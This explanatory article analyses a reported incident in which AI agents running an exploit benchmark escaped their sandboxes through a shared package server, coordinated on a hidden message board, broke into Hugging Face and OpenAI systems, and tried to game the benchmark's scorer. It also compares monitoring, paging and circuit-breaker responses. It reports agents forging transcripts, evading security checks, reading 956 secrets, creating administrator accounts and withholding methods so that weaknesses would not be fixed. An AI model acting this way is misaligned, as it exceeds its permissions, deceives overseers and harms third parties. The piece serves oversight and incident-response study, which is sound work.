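Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. Two of them work for METR, which tests what AI models can do and what risks they pose, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

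OpenAI used ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and gave each its own sandbox without internet access, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal server. The agents discovered they could leave messages for each other on that server, and they used flaws in it to reach the internet.

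Many of the agents were looking for a way to cheat because their task was impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some agents acted as coordinators, and one of these sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

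On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, agents extracted confidential data from one of the company's servers, and in the afternoon they ran their own commands on it. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level control over several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

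Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes thousands of actions from a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and a log of more than 17,000 events. Over the four days from 10 to 13 July, 17,000 events would average about 177 an hour, and about 24 per agent for the whole period. The events were surely spread unevenly, but many of the agents probably did too little for a per-agent limit to stop them.

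The activity as a whole was fast and produced a lot of traffic. Hundreds of agents joined the attack within a few hours on 11 July. On OpenAI's package server, they created about 1.1 million entries in five days, or roughly 9,000 an hour, most of them fragments of files they were sharing. In an earlier episode, agents had overloaded the server, which stopped working on 4 July. An agent trying to stay below a traffic limit would have avoided overloading it.

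Pooling the agents' activity would have been fairly easy here, at least for OpenAI. The agents gave themselves names, addressed about 25,000 messages to particular recipients and, towards the end, began signing some of them cryptographically to prevent impersonation. OpenAI had set up the server for downloading packages, so counting all the entries that agents created there might have revealed the message board within hours. Hugging Face saw only its own end of the attack and had to piece together scattered signals.

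### The alarms and what followed them

Several people and systems noticed something before the break-in on 11 July.

| Date | Signal | What followed | Time from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no stop | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI reported a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue | 14 days before |
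| 5 July | An alert at OpenAI after the package server failed | Staff shut the server down and set up a new one, and tests resumed on 7 July | 6 days before |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face connected several suspicious signals | It locked out the remaining agents | About 2 days after |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI reported unusual use of access rights | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later | 8 days after |

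The alert of 27 June shows that a detector can achieve little unless people act on its warnings. Staff investigated the alert and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They had the right explanation two weeks before the break-in but let the test continue. OpenAI says that even in early July, the managers responsible for security incidents did not recognise that the agents' communication was important. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a rogue agent may not need to evade detection if it can rely on people not paying attention.

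The staff acted on 5 July, but they treated the problem mainly as a server fault. They removed the credentials that all the agents shared and blocked the vulnerable functions. The new server went online early on 6 July, and agents used it to reach the internet about 47 hours later. That evening they began building a new message board. Some of these agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI's investigation found that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

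The alert of 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended almost a week earlier. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a password store, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. They also took control of a machine outside their sandbox and created an administrator account. An agent completed its assigned task three minutes before staff began stopping the test.

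The alert arrived shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The company doesn't say whether the hour caused the delay. Its alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face, so staff working only office hours would have been off duty for these alerts and most of the attack.

The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. It contacted Hugging Face and learned that the company had already replaced two of the credentials in response to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face's investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the agents' storage account. Each company had part of the evidence, and the connection took a week to emerge.

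Most of the time lost since the first signals in May and June therefore passed between a signal and an effective response. Detection also failed in the attack itself. Between 8 and 13 July, no alarm at OpenAI led anyone to the agents, although they were again using a message board and the internet. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring system, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert would have helped only if the team had reacted differently than in June.

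Luck also limited the damage. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think some external process ended the runs, since the agents had not expected to run out of budget together. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

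Hugging Face lost some time during its investigation because the commercial AI models it tried first refused to analyse the attack. Their safety rules could not tell someone investigating malicious commands from someone planning to use them. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

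### What the agents tried to hide

The agents did try to evade checks, but they were mostly trying to fool ExploitGym's scorer rather than get past the checks that mattered to overseers. They had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any code not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated codes and received full marks.

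The agents had taken the idea from the ExploitGym paper, which describes how a solution should be judged. Much of what they did later, including the attack on Hugging Face, was meant to find out how the scorer worked and how to get past it. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it.

This complicates the case for keeping limits secret. These agents were unsure about a check and went looking for the answer, rather than behaving more cautiously as overseers may expect. The search did more harm than the cheating would have. Telling them the truth would not have been a good solution either, because they would then have easily cheated on the test.

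Some agents that were nearly out of budget also volunteered for experiments that might crash their own sandbox or spoil their score, so that others could learn from the result. After one such agent fell silent, the others warned everyone not to repeat its experiment. A secret random limit would do little to deter an agent that accepts the loss of one instance for the benefit of the rest.

The agents were less good at drawing conclusions. When sandboxes began restarting unexpectedly, some agents claimed to have found patterns based on very little evidence, and other agents soon disproved those claims. An agent that tried to infer a limit's time window from a few refusals could make the same kind of mistake, although a fixed limit is much easier to work out than the cause of a crash.

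Wijk and colleagues also searched the transcripts for attempts to avoid security checks and human attention. The agents often reasoned about getting around automated checks, such as a scanner that rejected files containing passwords, or Hugging Face's blocks on certain network addresses. In the examples the researchers saw, the agents were mostly trying to remove whatever blocked their next step. They seldom thought about hiding from people, but a few gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions.

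One agent came somewhat closer to deliberate restraint. It considered withholding a method from the other agents until it had used it, because a "swarm" might cause someone to fix the weakness. That is a reason to limit total activity, but the agent was concerned about losing access rather than staying below a threshold.

The search could have missed better examples. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They also ran a final search for sophisticated evasion of security systems but didn't have time to read much of the result.

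The agents also developed ways to make a transcript show a different command or result from the real one. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain such falsifications. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be referring to different logs, but the disagreement matters for anyone who counts actions. A count taken at the server that carries out a request is harder for an agent to falsify than one from the agent's transcript.

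### How well agents can stay hidden

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust.

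According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could do software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as the result was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. They could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down.

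These conclusions assume that somebody investigates and wants to stop the agents. On 27 June the investigators at OpenAI found the message board without much trouble, but the agents carried on because nobody saw a need to stop them. The findings also date from before July, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR let companies withdraw from the study without public notice and redact information about themselves, so the findings may be somewhat too favourable.

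METR also tested the monitors. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR says monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do most of their difficult reasoning in writing, so they would find it much harder to plan such an attack unnoticed.

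Monitoring an agent's reasoning is particularly useful against low-and-slow activity. An agent that wants to stay below a limit for weeks has to work out where the limit is and keep track of how much it has done. If it writes any of this in its reasoning, a monitor can raise an alarm on the first day, whereas CUSUM would raise one only after enough excess activity had added up. OpenAI found that its agents were very open about deception in their reasoning. If a model's reasoning did not reveal its plans, overseers would again depend on counts of its activity.

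### Harm before the stop

The loss from an attack depends on how fast the harm accumulates and how long it continues:

harm before the stop = total rate × (detection delay + response delay)

The total rate is the number of harmful actions that all instances together take per hour, so it grows with the number of instances. The detection delay is the time from the start of the harmful activity to the first alarm, and the response delay is the time from that alarm until the activity stops. On 19 July, the response delay was five and a half hours. At the average rate in Hugging Face's log, a delay that long would allow nearly 1,000 further actions.

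Saving an hour in detection helps as much as saving an hour in response, so overseers should usually work on the longer delay. Which delay is longer depends on the attack. The single account from earlier adds 5 harmful actions an hour. An alarm at 130 takes 161 hours on average to catch it, and CUSUM takes 29. Another attack might use a fleet of 100 instances that together take 1,000 harmful actions an hour until they finish a task of 10,000 actions. Suppose a pooled count catches the fleet after one hour, a better detector would need only half an hour, and nobody responds for 12 hours because the alarm comes in the evening.

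| Arrangement | Harmful actions by the slow account | Harmful actions by the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| First detector, response after 12 hours | 865 | 10,000 (task finished) |
| Better detector, response after 12 hours | 205 | 10,000 (task finished) |
| First detector, response after 1 hour | 810 | 2,000 |
| Better detector, response after 1 hour | 150 | 1,500 |

A better detector prevents 660 of the slow account's 865 harmful actions, while a faster response prevents only 55. Against the fleet, a better detector by itself prevents none of the harm, because the agents finish their task while the staff are asleep. A faster response prevents 80% of it.

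The formula assumes that all actions do equal harm, which is often wrong. On 19 July, the agents' most important action was probably reading the 956 secrets, which they had done within 2 hours and 40 minutes of the alert. A response after three hours would have been almost twice as fast as the real one but still too late to prevent this.

The formula also holds only if the stop is complete. On 19 July, agents from another model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the package server. To end their access, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. It reported shutting down all work with the model family involved by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that had been running with little traffic. Overseers should therefore keep measuring the rate after a stop, since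 a lower rate may mean that they have found only some of the instances.

### Paging, suspension and circuit breakers

An alarm can alert a person, suspend one instance automatically or halt the whole fleet. These responses differ in speed and in how much damage they do if the alarm is false.

Calling a person causes the least disruption, since nothing stops until somebody has looked at the case. But the response is delayed while that person wakes up, logs in, understands the alarm and finds out which instances to stop. In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, an alarm set at 180 actions an hour would also go off falsely about eight times a day, causing two or three unnecessary calls a night.

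Automatic suspension takes seconds. If it stopped each of those eight accounts for an hour, the fleet would lose 8 of its 240,000 working hours a day. If each account waited 12 hours for a review, the loss would be 96 hours, or 0.04%. These totals don't show the effect on individual users, and a suspension could harm a hospital much more than someone tidying up old photographs.

Whether suspension is worth it depends on how many alarms are real. Suppose 100 accounts trigger alarms but only one alarm is real, and that account would take 5 harmful actions an hour for the 12 hours until a review. Suspending all 100 accounts prevents 60 harmful actions and wrongly stops 99 honest users. This is worthwhile if one harmful action does more than 1.65 times as much damage as one wrongful suspension, which is plausible for payments to a thief but not for most file reads.

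A circuit breaker halts every account, so it works against splitting even if overseers don't know which instances belong together. But each false alarm stops honest work too. If each of the eight daily false alarms halted all 10,000 accounts for an hour, the fleet would lose a third of its working time. With the alarm threshold at 200, which gives a false alarm about once every two weeks, it would lose 0.3%. A breaker should therefore react only to rare and serious signals. Adversarial agents could also trip it on purpose to disrupt honest work, just as strangers can lock people out of their accounts by entering wrong passwords.

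Market-wide circuit breakers are only a partial model for halting AI agents. Traders are at their desks during a 15-minute halt and can use it to reconsider. If a fleet of agents restarts after 15 minutes while its overseers are asleep, it will continue where it left off. The halt would have to last until a person lifted it, so a false alarm at night would stop the agents for much longer.

Slowing the agents down is a compromise. If the first alarm automatically cut the fleet in the example to a tenth of its speed, the fleet would take 1,000 harmful actions before the alarm and 1,200 in the following 12 hours. The total of 2,200 is close to the 2,000 it would take if a person stopped it within an hour. Honest agents would still make some progress during a false alarm. But slowing them works only if the limit applies to all the instances together, and it does little against harm that needs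 just one more action.

The safest way to stop an agent also depends on what it is doing. An agent stopped while moving a database may leave it in two incomplete halves, so letting it finish the current step before pausing can be safer than ending the process. Stopping an instance can also destroy evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimate that sandbox restarts erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the message board.

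Overseers can reasonably set a much lower threshold for stopping a test like ExploitGym than for suspending a paying customer. If OpenAI had wrongly halted ExploitGym on 27 June, it would have lost some computing time and delayed a measurement. The agents were also trying to break into software without the usual safeguards, so a false alarm would have done little harm compared with missing a real problem.

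### The response times since promised

Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", but does not say how soon the responder will act.

OpenAI has made more detailed commitments for the system that monitors its models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and someone is called at any hour for the most serious alerts. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would reverse the default of 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

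If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the response delay would be about an hour. With that delay, overseers would have stopped the agents shortly after 13:00 on 19 July, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, that day's alert came from a security tool that monitors the network and access rights, and the commitment is for alerts from the reasoning monitor. It is also unclear whether unusual use of access rights would have been considered serious enough to wake somebody.

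The staff also have to know what to pause. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert within a short time. A person could still prevent an unnecessary stop by responding in time, but agents would no longer continue all night because someone missed a call. OpenAI hasn't said how long the system would wait, and it plans to use it for tests, not for its customers' agents.
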